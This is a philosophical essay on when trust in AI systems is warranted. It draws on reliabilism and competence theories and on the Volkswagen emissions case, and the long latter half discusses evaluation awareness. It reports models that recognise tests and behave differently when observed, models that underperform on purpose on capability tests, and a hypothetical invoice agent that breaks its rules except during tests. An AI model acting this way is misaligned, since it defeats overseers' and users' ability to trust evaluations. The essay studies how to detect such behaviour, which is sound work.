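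Part of the difficulty, as with describing a method for sensitivity, is deciding which type of process Jonas is using. His process can be described as judging a machine, a legal model, or an unpolished copy by its prose, and these types may differ in reliability. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, distinguishes it from the problem of choosing the cases over which to measure reliability, which remains even after we settle on a type of process.

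Buijsman's main example is a person who cannot see an image but believes a program that reports a dog in it. A good program may be right on more than 90% of the test images its developers set aside. It would be very unreliable over all possible images, because a large number of them are meaningless static. It would also be unreliable over all realistic photographs. Buijsman cites a 2019 experiment by Michael Alcorn and others, in which a vision model recognised vehicles in their usual positions but got 97% of the possible poses wrong, classifying an overturned school bus as a snowplough. Reliability can also change over time. Programs that predicted demand for goods worked well until the pandemic changed what people bought. Yet people surely can gain justified beliefs from such programs, so Buijsman concludes that reliability must be judged over a smaller range than all possible cases.

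One could try to get the same result by describing the process more narrowly, as "believing the program about upright vehicles". Buijsman answers that most theories sort processes into types by what happens in the believer's mind, which doesn't change when a bus tips over. James Beebe's theory does allow narrower types, because it divides a process by any factor that statistically affects its success. But it keeps dividing until each type contains only true beliefs or only false ones. Someone who multiplies by adding gets 2 × 2 right and nearly everything else wrong, yet "multiplying 2 by 2 by adding" counts as a perfectly reliable process. "Judging an unpolished copy by its prose" likewise makes Jonas seem reliable, even though he can't tell which copies are polished.

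Another option is to measure reliability in normal circumstances. Buijsman doubts that this picks out the right cases, citing a program that classified gender from photographs. It was about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% accurate for the group with the worst results, although all the faces were normal. A user was arguably justified in believing its output about a white man, but not about a woman from that group.

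Buijsman proposes restricting the range to inputs similar to the actual one and beliefs with similar content. The range should also include cases where such a belief would have been correct but the process missed it. It should be reasonably large, and we should choose it without looking at where the process succeeds. Finally, the success must not be accidental, a notion that Buijsman leaves for later work.

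The proposal is about believing a program's outputs, but it also applies to assessing whole systems. For example, Jonas believes of each of seven copies that it very probably meets the standard, with a confidence of at least 0.90, and he is close enough on three. Clara believes this of copies 1, 2 and 10. Copy 3 deserved the same belief, so we judge her on four copies, and she is close enough on three. With so few cases, one mistake lowers her score a lot, but she still does much better than Jonas.

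This result doesn't depend on how common style programs are. Buijsman's similarity depends on the inputs themselves, not on how likely they are to turn up, and to Jonas a polished copy looks just like a good one. The polished copies would therefore count against him even if no centre had installed a style program yet, as long as installing one would be a plausible change. Under safety, they wouldn't count against him if that possibility were remote. It remains unclear how similar the inputs must be, and Buijsman concedes that setting the size of the range is a balancing act.

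The type of process also has to include the person, as Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*. Their example is a robot that explores buildings for the police when there may be a bomb inside. Its screen might read "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits stays cautious, so the same display can be part of a reliable process in one person and an unreliable one in another. They also hold that the required success rate depends on what is morally at stake, which helps specify Ferrario's "high proportion". A success rate of nine in ten might be enough for a first opinion on a tenancy, but not for deciding whether a room is safe to enter.

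Schmidt and Blatt add that people who act on a belief should not only form it by a reliable process but also have reasons to think the process reliable. Petra meets this condition, but Jonas doesn't, even at a centre where fluency is a reliable sign of legal ability.

### A good process that fails this time

Clara's confidence in copy 10 is 0.95 but should be 0.10. A colleague had saved copy 2's answers under copy 10's name, so Clara marked the wrong file.

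On Ferrario's 2024 account, her confidence is justified because her process is reliable, but it is not vindicated. That seems fair, since she did nothing wrong and justified beliefs can be false. Her trust in copy 10, though justified, is unwarranted under the causal definition, because copy 2's ability produced her confidence. The technician could have made copy 10 better or worse before the test without changing her confidence.

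Suppose that copy 10 happens to be good, with a chance of 0.95. Her confidence is then justified and vindicated, yet it still has nothing to do with copy 10. Reliabilism concerns how well the process does in general and whether the numbers match in this case, but it doesn't require that the process worked in this case. The causal definition does require that, but it wrongly includes Jonas's case. Ferrario's 2025 formula can exclude both mistakes if we read it strictly, as requiring that a reliable process produce the assessment and that the assessment respond to this system's capabilities.

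### Trusting through competence

Carter uses the idea of competence to connect the choice to trust with its outcome. A competence to trust is a disposition to trust successfully often enough, when the trustor is in proper shape and in a proper situation. The success rate required depends on the activity. A baseball player who hits safely 30% of the time may be competent, but a cyclist who falls off half the time is not.

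To be in proper shape, a trustor must be thinking normally and must not have been tricked or forced into trusting. In a proper situation, the risk to the trustor is within normal bounds, and so are the skill and effort the task requires of the trustee. Someone can be competent at trusting friends even if they would misjudge a friend who had been offered a fortune to betray them, because such an offer is outside the normal situation.

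Trust is apt when its success manifests this competence. Pazzi's trust was not apt, because it was decided by a coin toss, and neither is Clara's when copy 10 happens to be good. Jonas's case is harder, because Carter allows that trustors can be reliable without consciously endorsing what makes them so. If style programs are rare enough to count as abnormal, Jonas's taste for clear prose will lead him to sound models fairly often, and his trust may be apt.

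Carter describes a better kind of trust, which Jonas lacks. Mr. X, who overrates his charm, tells Mrs. Y an ordinary secret and she keeps it. His trust is apt because he is a competent judge of whom to trust with ordinary secrets. But he would just as readily have told her a secret she could have sold for a fortune, and his judgment about secrets like that is poor. He doesn't know where his competence ends, like a basketball player who scores from within his range without knowing its limits.

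Carter calls trust "convictive" when it is apt and the trustor's own competent assessment of the risk guided them to it. In another of Carter's examples, Sherlock judges correctly that he can trust Mrs. Hudson with a task, but he is bored and flips a coin to decide whether to do so. His trust is apt and his assessment is sound, but his trust is not convictive because the assessment did not guide him to it.

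Jonas doesn't know that his method stops working once someone polishes the prose. Petra's trust could be convictive if she knows this and asks about style programs before she relies on a new copy.

Carter is writing about trust between people, so some of this needs adapting for AI. A language model gains nothing by betraying a tenant. The bounds that matter most for Petra are probably how hard the questions are and how closely they resemble the ones she checked.

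Assessing a system this closely may seem incompatible with trusting it. In Carter's example, a parent who hires a babysitter and spends the evening watching them on a hidden camera fails to trust them. Carter replies that convictive trust mainly requires people to monitor their own competence rather than the trustee. Ferrario addresses the same tension by treating trust as a matter of degree, so that people trust a system more the less they monitor it while relying on it. Bob, who keeps rereading the documentation and interrupting colleagues for second opinions, relies on the system as appropriately as they do but trusts it less. What he learns may later justify checking less. Clara can likewise test a copy thoroughly before she relies on it and then stop monitoring it for a while.

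### What a trustor may take for granted

No assessment can cover everything. A poker player can play a hand superbly even if the power grid nearly failed, which would have left the room dark. Carter, following Ernest Sosa, calls conditions like working lights background conditions. They must hold for the person to be in proper shape and properly situated, but they have nothing to do with the skill itself. They may hold by luck and without the person's knowledge, and their fragility doesn't make the performance any worse.

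Carter illustrates trust with a loan that the borrower is to repay online. The lender may assume that the world's banking systems will not crash, that nobody has slipped a mind-altering drug into the lender's drink, and that hackers have not stolen the lender's identity. The lender's trust can be convictive even if a crash, a drugging or an identity theft could easily have happened.

Whether a normal test environment is also a background condition depends on what "normal" covers. Clara can assume that the computer's clock works and that the building won't lose power, but she can't just assume that her 100 questions resemble the ones tenants ask, that the file she marks came from the right copy, or that the copy behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A background condition must have nothing to do with the skill, and these last three bear directly on whether to trust the copy. Someone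 who trusts on the basis of tests has to take them into account, as an archer does the wind.

Carter lets the lender assume that nobody has hypnotised them, but this doesn't entitle a trustor to assume that a test isn't rigged, even though rigging may be just as hard to detect. Hypnosis takes away a person's ability to decide whom to trust, whereas a rigged test only gives them false evidence. Not having been tricked is part of being in proper shape, and Carter denies that trust is convictive if the trustor ignores a way they could easily fail to be in proper shape. Rigging that would have fooled even the most careful tester doesn't show that Clara is incompetent, but it does mean that she was not in proper shape, so her trust was not apt.

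The answer also depends on who is trusting. A tenant who hears that the centre has tested its model can hardly inspect the 100 questions, so the tenant is trusting the centre and has to consider whether its staff could have run a decent test and would have admitted a bad result.

### Trust passed on through others

Most users are in the tenant's position. Ferrario (2024) notes that they cannot run thousands of security tests before each decision, and may have to rely on certificates and summaries of other users' assessments. Schmidt and Blatt likewise consider certification the most important resource for most users and for the public.

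Jacovi and colleagues accept trust that comes through an expert evaluator, but when it rests on the developer they call the question of warrant ill-defined. With an evaluator, the chain is

capability → evaluator's result → user's trust

and the dependence *s* of trust on accuracy is the product of the links. If the published result changes by 0.8 points for each point of real accuracy, and the user's trust changes by 0.5 points for each point in the result, then *s* = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

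When trust rests on a developer's name, there may be hardly any causal chain from the program's trustworthiness to the user's trust. Piet trusted the mole program because its maker was famous. The maker's carefulness improved both the program and the maker's reputation, so it was a common cause, like the budget in Tom's case. Suppose the maker sells 40 products, its reputation equals their average accuracy, and Piet's trust follows that reputation exactly. If the technician changes only the mole program, *s* is well defined but very low, at 1/40, or 0.025. Piet's trust in the program is almost entirely unwarranted, even if his trust in the company is sound.

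Developers often test their own models and publish the results in documents such as model cards and factsheets. Jacovi and colleagues recommend these documents as a way to specify contracts, and they like the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. If a developer tests a model properly and publishes the score, a worse model gets a worse score and readers trust it less. The chain and the result of the manipulation test are the same as with an outside laboratory.

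Jacovi and colleagues' distinction is therefore between evidence about a particular system and general confidence in its developer, not between evaluators and developers as such. If an outside certifier copies the developer's figures without checking them, relying on the certificate still means relying on the developer's word.

Developers have stronger motives than outsiders to interfere with the chain, and some kinds of interference do more damage than others. Suppose one developer publishes every score. A second runs five tests of 100 fresh questions each and publishes only the best score. A third publishes a score only if it is at least 90%, and users who see no score assume 90% because they recognize the developer's name. The table gives the accuracy that users will expect in each case. It uses the average best-of-five score for the second developer and ignores chance variation for the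 other two.

| Real accuracy | Every score published | Best of five published | Only scores of 90% or more published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | about 93% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | about 85% | 90% |
| 70% | 70% | about 75% | 90% |

Publishing the best of five scores makes users too confident, but their trust still follows accuracy, with *s* at about 0.9. These users resemble Leila, who always added 15 points, and anyone who knows about the practice can roughly correct for it. Withholding low scores does more harm. The developer reports every published score honestly, and trust follows accuracy exactly when accuracy is above 90%, but below 90% *s* is zero and users have no more protection than Tom had.

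In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, Carter argues that cooperation goes fully well only when both sides succeed through competence. The trustor must choose well, and the trustee must do the job because it is trustworthy. When trust passes through an evaluator, the user mostly needs skill at choosing evaluators. A hospital that cannot test a program itself can still ask whether the developer promised, before running the test, to publish the score whatever the result.

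## Systems that behave well only under the conditions observed

Even a score that a developer promised in advance to publish describes only how a system behaved during testing. Volkswagen built cars that exploited this limit of testing. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected official emissions tests. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and made them less effective in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay $4.3 billion in criminal penalties and civil claims.

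According to the EPA, the limit for the diesel Jetta was 0.07 grams per mile. At 40 times that limit, a car emits 2.8 grams per mile, more than twice the 1.25 grams that the US standard of the mid-1990s allowed. The comparison is rough because the two standards work differently.

A buyer who chose a Jetta for its test result seemed to have an excellent reason to trust it. The engine's performance caused the result, which caused the trust. An ordinary dirty engine would have failed, and the buyer would have bought something else. The test didn't have the flaw that spoiled Amina's, whose questions had leaked. It measured the car's actual emissions, which were within the limit. The car was able to run cleanly, but it did so only during the test.

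### Changed data and registered tests

AI systems can also do well in tests and badly afterwards, often because the data have changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions systems that misclassify images when the background lighting shifts. It also describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a simulated world. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Until then, nobody could have told from the agent's record whether it had learned to find coins or to go to that spot.

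The agent did not respond to being tested, so a tester could have exposed its fault by moving the coin. Changing the test conditions in this way won't expose the fault in a system that detects signs of a test and behaves differently because of them, since it will behave well whenever it detects a test.

Here, a system "registers" a test if signs of the test affect its internal state or output. Researchers usually call this evaluation awareness, without claiming that the system is conscious. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed their software to respond to signs of a test, but a language model might learn to do so without anyone intending it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models which learned about evaluations in training may behave more safely during them, even when their output never mentions a test.

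Both the coin agent and the Volkswagen engine show conditional good behaviour, meaning that they behave well only under the conditions in which they were observed.

### How often models register a test

In 2025, Needham and colleagues introduced the term "evaluation awareness" and showed that leading language models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use better than chance. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that models "now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests".

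Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs that six models with public weights can tell evaluation from real use. They averaged the difference in each model's internal activity across 16 pairs of prompts, which differed only in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or to an evaluator. They then checked whether the same difference separated real chats from questions in a published test of honesty. Given one random chat and one random test question, this measure identified which was which more than 70% of the time at each model's best layer, compared with 50% by chance.

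The models rarely mentioned tests in their answers. The team collected 3,000 answers to the honesty questions from each model and had another AI model grade them for any sign that the writer had recognised a test. It found at least a weak sign in 6.1% of answers from one model and 0.17% from another. The internal measure barely predicted which answers these were, with a correlation below 0.19. Real chats and test questions also differ in style and topic, so the internal measure may partly reflect those differences, though the team matched the 16 pairs to limit this.

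A model's writing is a poor guide to whether it has registered that it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats written remarks about a test as a lower bound on how often models register one, partly because outsiders often see only some of a model's reasoning. Asking the model doesn't solve the problem because, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* points out, its answer doesn't reveal whether it registered the test while working on the original task.

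Developers report similar findings in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's testing. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Of the individual turns in those conversations, 6.5% showed such signs only internally, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both, while another 9.4% were unclear. Reading only the text would have revealed about one in seven of the clear cases.

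Anthropic has also held back results for this reason. Willison (2025) quotes its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which omits the full results of tests that placed the model in extreme situations, such as an opportunity for blackmail. The model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic expected that it also recognized tests without saying so, and did not trust the results to show how it would behave in real situations of that kind. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess another leading model because it so often remarked that it was being tested.

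### Whether it changes what they do

Detecting a test is harmless if the system would have behaved the same way anyway, like a driver who notices a speed camera but was already keeping to the limit. It becomes a problem when the system's behaviour depends on detecting the test, which researchers have shown is possible. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a harmless laboratory model trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in program code, when it detects an evaluation and to leave them out in ordinary use.

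Evidence about models that nobody trained in this way is mixed. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, studied three models that write out their reasoning. They used 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, with realistic details in one version and obviously invented ones in the other. In 7% to 23% of cases, drawn from some of these requests and a second public set, the models' reasoning suggested that they were being tested. The researchers then edited the models' weights to make such remarks rarer or more common. In one model, the rate fell from 17.7% to 0.8% or rose to 57.9%, depending on the edit.

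These edits also changed how often the models carried out harmful requests, but whether the rate rose or fell depended on the model and the task. When the details were obviously invented, increasing recognition made the models comply more often. A test can therefore make a model look either worse or better than it is in real use.

OpenAI states that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests based on behaviour. For example, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, the model behaved worse in some cases. However, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study that compared how often 25 models complied with requests when they were apparently under observation and when they were not. The rates differed by more than 1% in only five models.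 Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports much more written recognition of tests than in earlier models, but "only modest behavioral effects".

Models often recognise when they are being tested, and this usually seems to change their behaviour little. That is reassuring about everyday tasks, but less so about rare and serious situations. Testers can mostly study such situations only by inventing them, and models seem likely to recognise invented situations as tests.

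OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would go beyond the target it had permission to work on when given a difficult or impossible task. Astra never did, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show. A model that stays within its permissions only during tests would get the same 0% as one that always does.

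### Two systems with the same record

In a hypothetical case, Elena, the treasurer of a charity, wants an AI agent to pay invoices. The contract is that the agent will hold back any invoice no manager has approved. She can choose between two systems. System A always holds back unapproved invoices, while System B does so only when it detects that it is being tested, and pays every invoice in real use. Both held back all 200 unapproved invoices in the same published test, and System B detected the test every time.

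Elena buys A. She has never heard of systems like B and would have trusted B just as much. Her trust follows the published score, but she caps it at 99% because no test can prove a system perfect.

| Situation | Held back in tests | Held back in real use | Elena's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as supplied | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| A with its checking of approvals damaged | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| B as supplied | 100% | 0% | 99% |
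| B with its checking of approvals damaged | 70% | 0% | 70% |

Damaging the part that checks for approval would change her trust, whichever system she had bought. Her trust in A is therefore warranted under a literal reading of Jacovi and colleagues' definition, and so would be her trust in B. But if someone swapped A for B overnight, or retrained A until it behaved like B, the share of unapproved invoices held back in real use would fall from 100% to zero, and her trust would stay at 99%. The dependence *s*, defined in the section on the manipulation test, is about 1 for the damage and 0 for the swap.

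A strict reader of Woodward would accept only the swap as an intervention. If the contract concerns real use, the cause to manipulate is behaviour in real use. The damage changes that behaviour, but it also directly changes the test score, on which Elena's trust depends. The damage therefore affects her trust by a route that bypasses the supposed cause, which Woodward's conditions forbid.

That reading rules out too much. For any test, one can imagine a change that affects only untested cases, so the problem of induction alone would make all trust based on tests unwarranted, whatever the system was like. Ruth's trust in the mole program would be unwarranted too, not just Elena's.

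A claim that trustworthiness caused someone's trust should specify the alternative being compared. Elena trusts A because it is a good system rather than a generally bad one, which would have scored badly. She does not trust it because it is A rather than B. Her trust is warranted with respect to faults that show up in tests, but not those that appear only outside them. A claim of warrant should therefore specify the kinds of fault it covers as well as the range of accuracy.

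Which kinds matter depends on what could plausibly be wrong with the system. There is little reason to suspect that a simple mole classifier reads photographs correctly only during tests. It is reasonable to suspect that a diesel engine performs well only during tests, given the 2015 emissions scandal, and the same is true of language models that can detect when they are being tested.

### Sensitivity, safety and reliability

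Sensitivity concerns the nearest possibility in which A breaks the contract in real use. Suppose A's developer also trained B and chose between them at the last minute. Then the nearest such possibility is one in which Elena has B and still trusts it. Her trust in A beyond the observed conditions is therefore insensitive, even though A fully deserves it. More tests of the same kind would not help, because B would pass them too.

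If the developer had never come close to making anything like B, the nearest possibility might instead be an ordinary defect that the tests would have caught, and then her trust would be sensitive. It isn't obvious how to compare the two possibilities' distances from the actual world. A world with B has the same test results as the actual world, but its system has an extra mechanism for telling tests from real use.

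Safety is an easier condition for trust in A to meet. Elena's trust is safe if she could not easily have been dealing with B, even if she can't tell the two apart. It is unsafe if the developer nearly sold B, or if the developer's training method often produces such systems. Whether her trust is safe therefore depends on how people make these systems, which the test record doesn't show.

For a reliabilist, whether Elena's trust is justified depends on how well her method works in general. Suppose 100 systems on the market have the same clean record, and 90 are like A and ten like B. Trusting every system with that record is then right nine times in ten. If that is reliable enough, her trust is justified, and it would be equally justified if she had bought one of the ten like B. Her method may do worse on Buijsman's proposal, because plausible systems like B would count against her even if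 nobody had built one yet, as the polished copies did against Jonas.

| Account | Trust in A | Trust in B |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation test, damage to both systems | warranted | warranted |
| Manipulation test, one system swapped for the other | unwarranted | unwarranted |
| Sensitivity | fails if B is the nearest alternative that breaks the contract | fails |
| Safety | passes if B is a remote possibility | fails |
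| Reliabilism | justified if systems like B are rare enough | justified if systems like B are rare enough |

Only sensitivity and safety can count Elena's trust in A as warranted and the same trust in B as unwarranted, because they depend on which system she actually has. She cannot find that out from the record.

### How much a clean record proves

Elena can do better if she treats the question as one of probability. Suppose that, before any tests, she puts the chance that she has B at 10%. The figure is invented, but some such figure is unavoidable. Let *m* be the chance that B mistakes a given test for real use and so pays an unapproved invoice, in full view of the tester. A never fails. After *n* clean results, the probability that she has B is

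P(B) = 0.1(1 − *m*)ⁿ / [0.1(1 − *m*)ⁿ + 0.9].

If B recognises every test, *m* is zero and the formula gives 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), which is 10% again. The two hundred tests haven't changed her estimate, and no number of further tests would. She should also be at most 90% confident, not 99%, that any given unapproved invoice will be held back, because there is a 10% chance that she has B.

Now suppose that the tests are well disguised, and B has a 5% chance of mistaking each one for real use. After 100 clean results, the probability that the system is B falls to about 0.07%.

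| Chance that B mistakes a test for real use | After 10 clean results | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 9.6% | 6.3% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 3.9% | below 0.001% |
| 5% | 6.2% | 0.07% | below 0.001% |

A disguise that works one time in 20 is therefore very useful if each test gives B a new chance to make the mistake. But if 100 tests are variations on three stories, and B reacts the same way to every version of a story, it has only three chances. The probability then falls only from 10% to 8.7%. Anthropic's withheld tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 had this weakness because they consisted of many similar versions of three core scenarios, as Willison's quotation shows.

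Elena also has to interpret the results correctly. If B mistakes 5% of the disguised tests for real use, it will score about 95%. If she took that for ordinary accuracy, she would trust B almost as much as A, although B would fail every time in real use. But in this example, a single payment of an unapproved invoice proves that she has B, because A never makes that mistake. Real systems also fail for ordinary reasons, so a tester would have to investigate each failure before concluding anything.

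### Able to keep the contract, or disposed to keep it

Jacovi and colleagues did not discuss systems like B, but their paper has two ideas that apply to them. The first is that every contract includes a context. Both systems keep the contract to hold back unapproved invoices in the published test, but only A keeps the contract to hold them back in the charity's daily work. B's fault is that it breaks this second contract, though knowing this gives Elena no way to find out which system she has.

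The other resource is their ideal of an evaluation that only a capable system could pass. Testing a system with data rests on three assumptions. Amina's leaked test violated one of them, and B affects each differently.

The data must represent the cases that matter. Elena could take all 200 invoices from her own files and still not meet this requirement, because B can recognize the test by some feature that is absent from real use. That feature makes no difference to A. Whether the data are representative therefore depends on the system as well as the data, so Elena cannot check it by studying the invoices alone.

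The data must also stay current. Jacovi and colleagues have in mind gradual change, such as new kinds of customer or new habits of speech. For B, the change that matters is the end of the tests, which happens in a single day and can leave the invoices exactly the same.

Finally, a good result must imply that the system is capable of keeping the contract. B can recognise an unapproved invoice and hold it back, as it did 200 times. So the test meets the ideal standard as worded, since only capable systems pass, and B passes because it is capable.

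The weak point in defining trustworthiness as being capable of maintaining the contract is the word "capable". The definition leaves out willingness on the grounds that the developer's intentions show up in what the system can do. Volkswagen is a counterexample, because its engines could meet the emissions limit and the company's intentions showed up in when the software used that capability.

One could defend the definition by stressing "maintaining". A system that keeps a contract on Monday and breaks it on Tuesday has not maintained it, so perhaps B was never capable in the intended sense. This reading gives the right verdict, but it takes "capable" to mean "disposed", and the definition would be clearer if it said so. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it would keep it in nearly all the conditions that the contract covers. On this definition B is not trustworthy in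 real use, so trust in B cannot be caused by trustworthiness and therefore cannot be warranted.

The same distinction explains some poor test results, in which a model has an ability that it does not display. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

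A thing's behavior in a test is not always a sign of the disposition it seems to display, a problem philosophers have studied with examples about fragile things. A glass wrapped in thick foam is fragile but doesn't break when dropped, because the foam masks its fragility. A steel cup with a small explosive inside might fly apart when dropped, although steel isn't fragile, because the explosive mimics fragility.

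B fits either description. One can say that signs of a test mask its disposition to pay everything, or that they mimic a disposition to check for approval, which it lacks. Either way, Elena learns that the test itself produces the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. Masks can also hide good dispositions. If the charity's network fails to pass on the managers' approvals, A will hold back everything, including invoices it ought to pay, and a hasty observer would call it useless.

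Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, discusses a theory by the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp that defines trustworthiness as a strong enough disposition to meet one's obligations. On their view, a machine can have obligations because it has functions. A knife's function is to cut, partly because its designer meant it to cut and partly because knives have cut well in the past, which helps explain why there are still knives. When the designer's purpose and this history diverge, the history usually counts for more. A program that detects cancer has an obligation to recognise tumours in normal conditions, meaning the conditions in which its success explains why it is still around.

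Under this theory, whether B meets its obligations depends on why B still exists. If customers keep it because it handles their invoices well, then its normal conditions are those of daily work, and B fails in them. If instead the developer trained many versions and kept B because it had the best test results, then the tests are its normal conditions, and B meets its obligations perfectly. Volkswagen's software would meet its obligations equally well, since it stayed in use for years because the cars passed their tests.

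Carter's own objection also supports this. The function of YouTube's recommendation system is to keep people watching. If that creates the relevant kind of obligation, the system is highly trustworthy even when it keeps them watching conspiracy videos. If only the function of representing things accurately counts, then AlphaCode, which Google DeepMind built to write useful code, can't be trustworthy. Combining the two theories avoids both results. Trustworthiness can be a disposition, as Simion and Kelp say, while the contract determines what the system must be disposed to do. Elena relies on the agent to hold back unapproved invoices in daily work, and the reason the agent is on the market doesn't matter.

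Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, reach a similar conclusion without referring to dispositions. They argue that trust in an AI assistant is justified only with regard to competence and alignment, where alignment concerns whether the interests, values or incentives of assistants, developers and users agree. A and B are equally competent but differ in alignment. The requirement also covers developers, so it fits the Volkswagen case, where the company was competent but its interests conflicted with the public's interest in clean air.

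They grant that the system's actual trustworthiness is what ultimately matters, but they ask whether the evidence supports trusting it, since people have only their evidence to go on. By that standard, Elena's trust would be equally justified in A and B.

### Narrower contracts, better tests and evidence from inside

One response is to trust the system only under the conditions in which someone has observed it. This often works when the problem is a change in the data. For example, a clinic can use a program only on photographs taken in the same lighting as the test images. It doesn't work when the system behaves well only during tests, because people need the system for real work, such as handling invoices.

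Elena could reproduce the test conditions in her daily work by having a colleague check every payment before it leaves the bank. If B detects the checks, it will behave well, and if it doesn't detect them, the colleague will catch its mistakes. But the charity would then be doing much of the work it bought B to do, and the more closely it watched B, the less it would trust B in Ferrario's sense.

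Disguised tests are more promising, as the calculation showed. The blogger ngloverr reports in *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation* that OpenAI has replayed 1.3 million real conversations, with personal details removed, to see how a new model would respond before release, and that the models hardly ever noticed they were being tested. Real conversations make a test hard to recognize, but they contain only what users have already asked. If B misbehaves only in some rare situation, that situation may not appear even in a million conversations.

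It is also hard to know how closely a test resembles real use from the model's side. The value of 100 clean results depends almost entirely on *m*, the chance that B mistakes a test for real use. A tester who estimates *m* from what the model writes is likely to overestimate it, since models recognize many tests without mentioning them. If Elena believes *m* is 5% and it is actually 0.5%, she will think the chance of B has fallen to 0.07% when it is still above 6%.

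Volkswagen had been selling cars with the software since model year 2009 when wider tests led to its discovery. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, raised questions in 2014 about the cars' emissions in use, and that the authorities then uncovered the software. In September 2015 the EPA announced that it would add screening for such devices to its checks.

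For AI, the closest equivalent is to study how a system behaves after release. Jacovi and colleagues consider such data the most faithful sample of general behaviour, though they note that nobody controls which cases it contains. An AI system's behaviour can also be harder to assess than exhaust fumes, which are easy to measure once someone thinks to test a car on the road. An auditor may need an hour to establish whether an agent should have paid a particular invoice, and by then the money has gone.

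A tester could instead examine the system's internals. A programmer with access to a Volkswagen engine's code could find the instructions that responded to a test, but a neural network has no such lines to read. Internal measures like the one Heidari and colleagues used can indicate whether a model registers a test, but that isn't enough to identify B, since A may also register tests and behave no differently. To tell them apart, a tester would need to know whether registering a test affects the model's behaviour.

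An experimenter can investigate this with an intervention in Woodward's sense, by suppressing the system's internal sign that it is being tested while leaving the test in place. A would still hold back unapproved invoices, but B would start paying them. Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method is still crude. Heidari and colleagues found that strong interventions could degrade a model's output in general, and that one model sometimes returned nothing. A system that behaves badly after an intervention may just be damaged, and one that behaves well may have detected the test in a way the experimenter missed.

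Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, but that reasoning may become less informative. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that problems in Astra are harder for an overseer to detect.

Imperfect evidence from a system's internals can still be very useful. Suppose an internal check would expose B half the time and would never wrongly flag A. A clean result would cut the probability of B from 10% to about 5.3%, roughly the same reduction as passing 13 or 14 disguised tests with *m* at 5%. Unlike those tests, the check could expose B even if B never mistook a test for real use. If the check and the disguised tests would miss B for unrelated reasons, Elena can combine their results.

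Manzini and colleagues recommend gathering evidence about the design of the assistant, the practices of the organisation behind it and its oversight by third parties. Such evidence could change the 10% Elena started with. If she learned that the developer had rewarded the agent in training for high scores on tests much like the published one, she might put the chance of B at 30%. A hundred clean results on disguised tests with *m* at 5% would still lower it to about 0.25%, but it would stay at 30% after any number of tests that B recognised.

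## Experiments on what causes people's trust

The invented cases, such as Ruth's and Elena's, include the reason for each person's trust, but researchers need experiments to find out why real people trust a system. Jacovi and colleagues turn their definition into a protocol for such experiments. The experimenter measures a person's trust in a system, changes the system's actual trustworthiness, and measures the trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the person's trust is warranted.

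Since trust requires vulnerability, they want tasks in which participants have something to lose and depend on the system's help, which is more likely when a task takes a lot of work. Of the seven public datasets they considered, only two or three met both conditions. In the clearest case, the task is to decide whether a clinical trial report shows that a treatment significantly changed an outcome. These reports average nearly 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words). By contrast, the entries in a dataset of commonsense questions average 28 tokens, and people can answer them without help and with nothing at risk.

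In 2021, Alon Jacovi and others found little work that tested whether trust in AI was warranted. One of the few studies they cite, by Harmanpreet Kaur and others, found unwarranted trust even among data scientists.

### Gaps in the protocol

The second measurement of trust can come too soon. Suppose an experimenter secretly lowers the accuracy of the mole program from 95% to 80%, and a doctor learns the laboratory result for every mole. The worse program has about a 38% chance of making at most one error in ten moles, and about a 7% chance of making at most one in 20. If the experimenter measures trust again after ten moles, even an attentive doctor may trust the program as much as before. A doctor who never sees the laboratory results may not notice the change no matter how long the experimenter waits.

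Trust can also change between the two measurements for unrelated reasons, such as boredom or a news story about AI. Researchers could measure this change in a control group, whose program stays the same, and subtract it.

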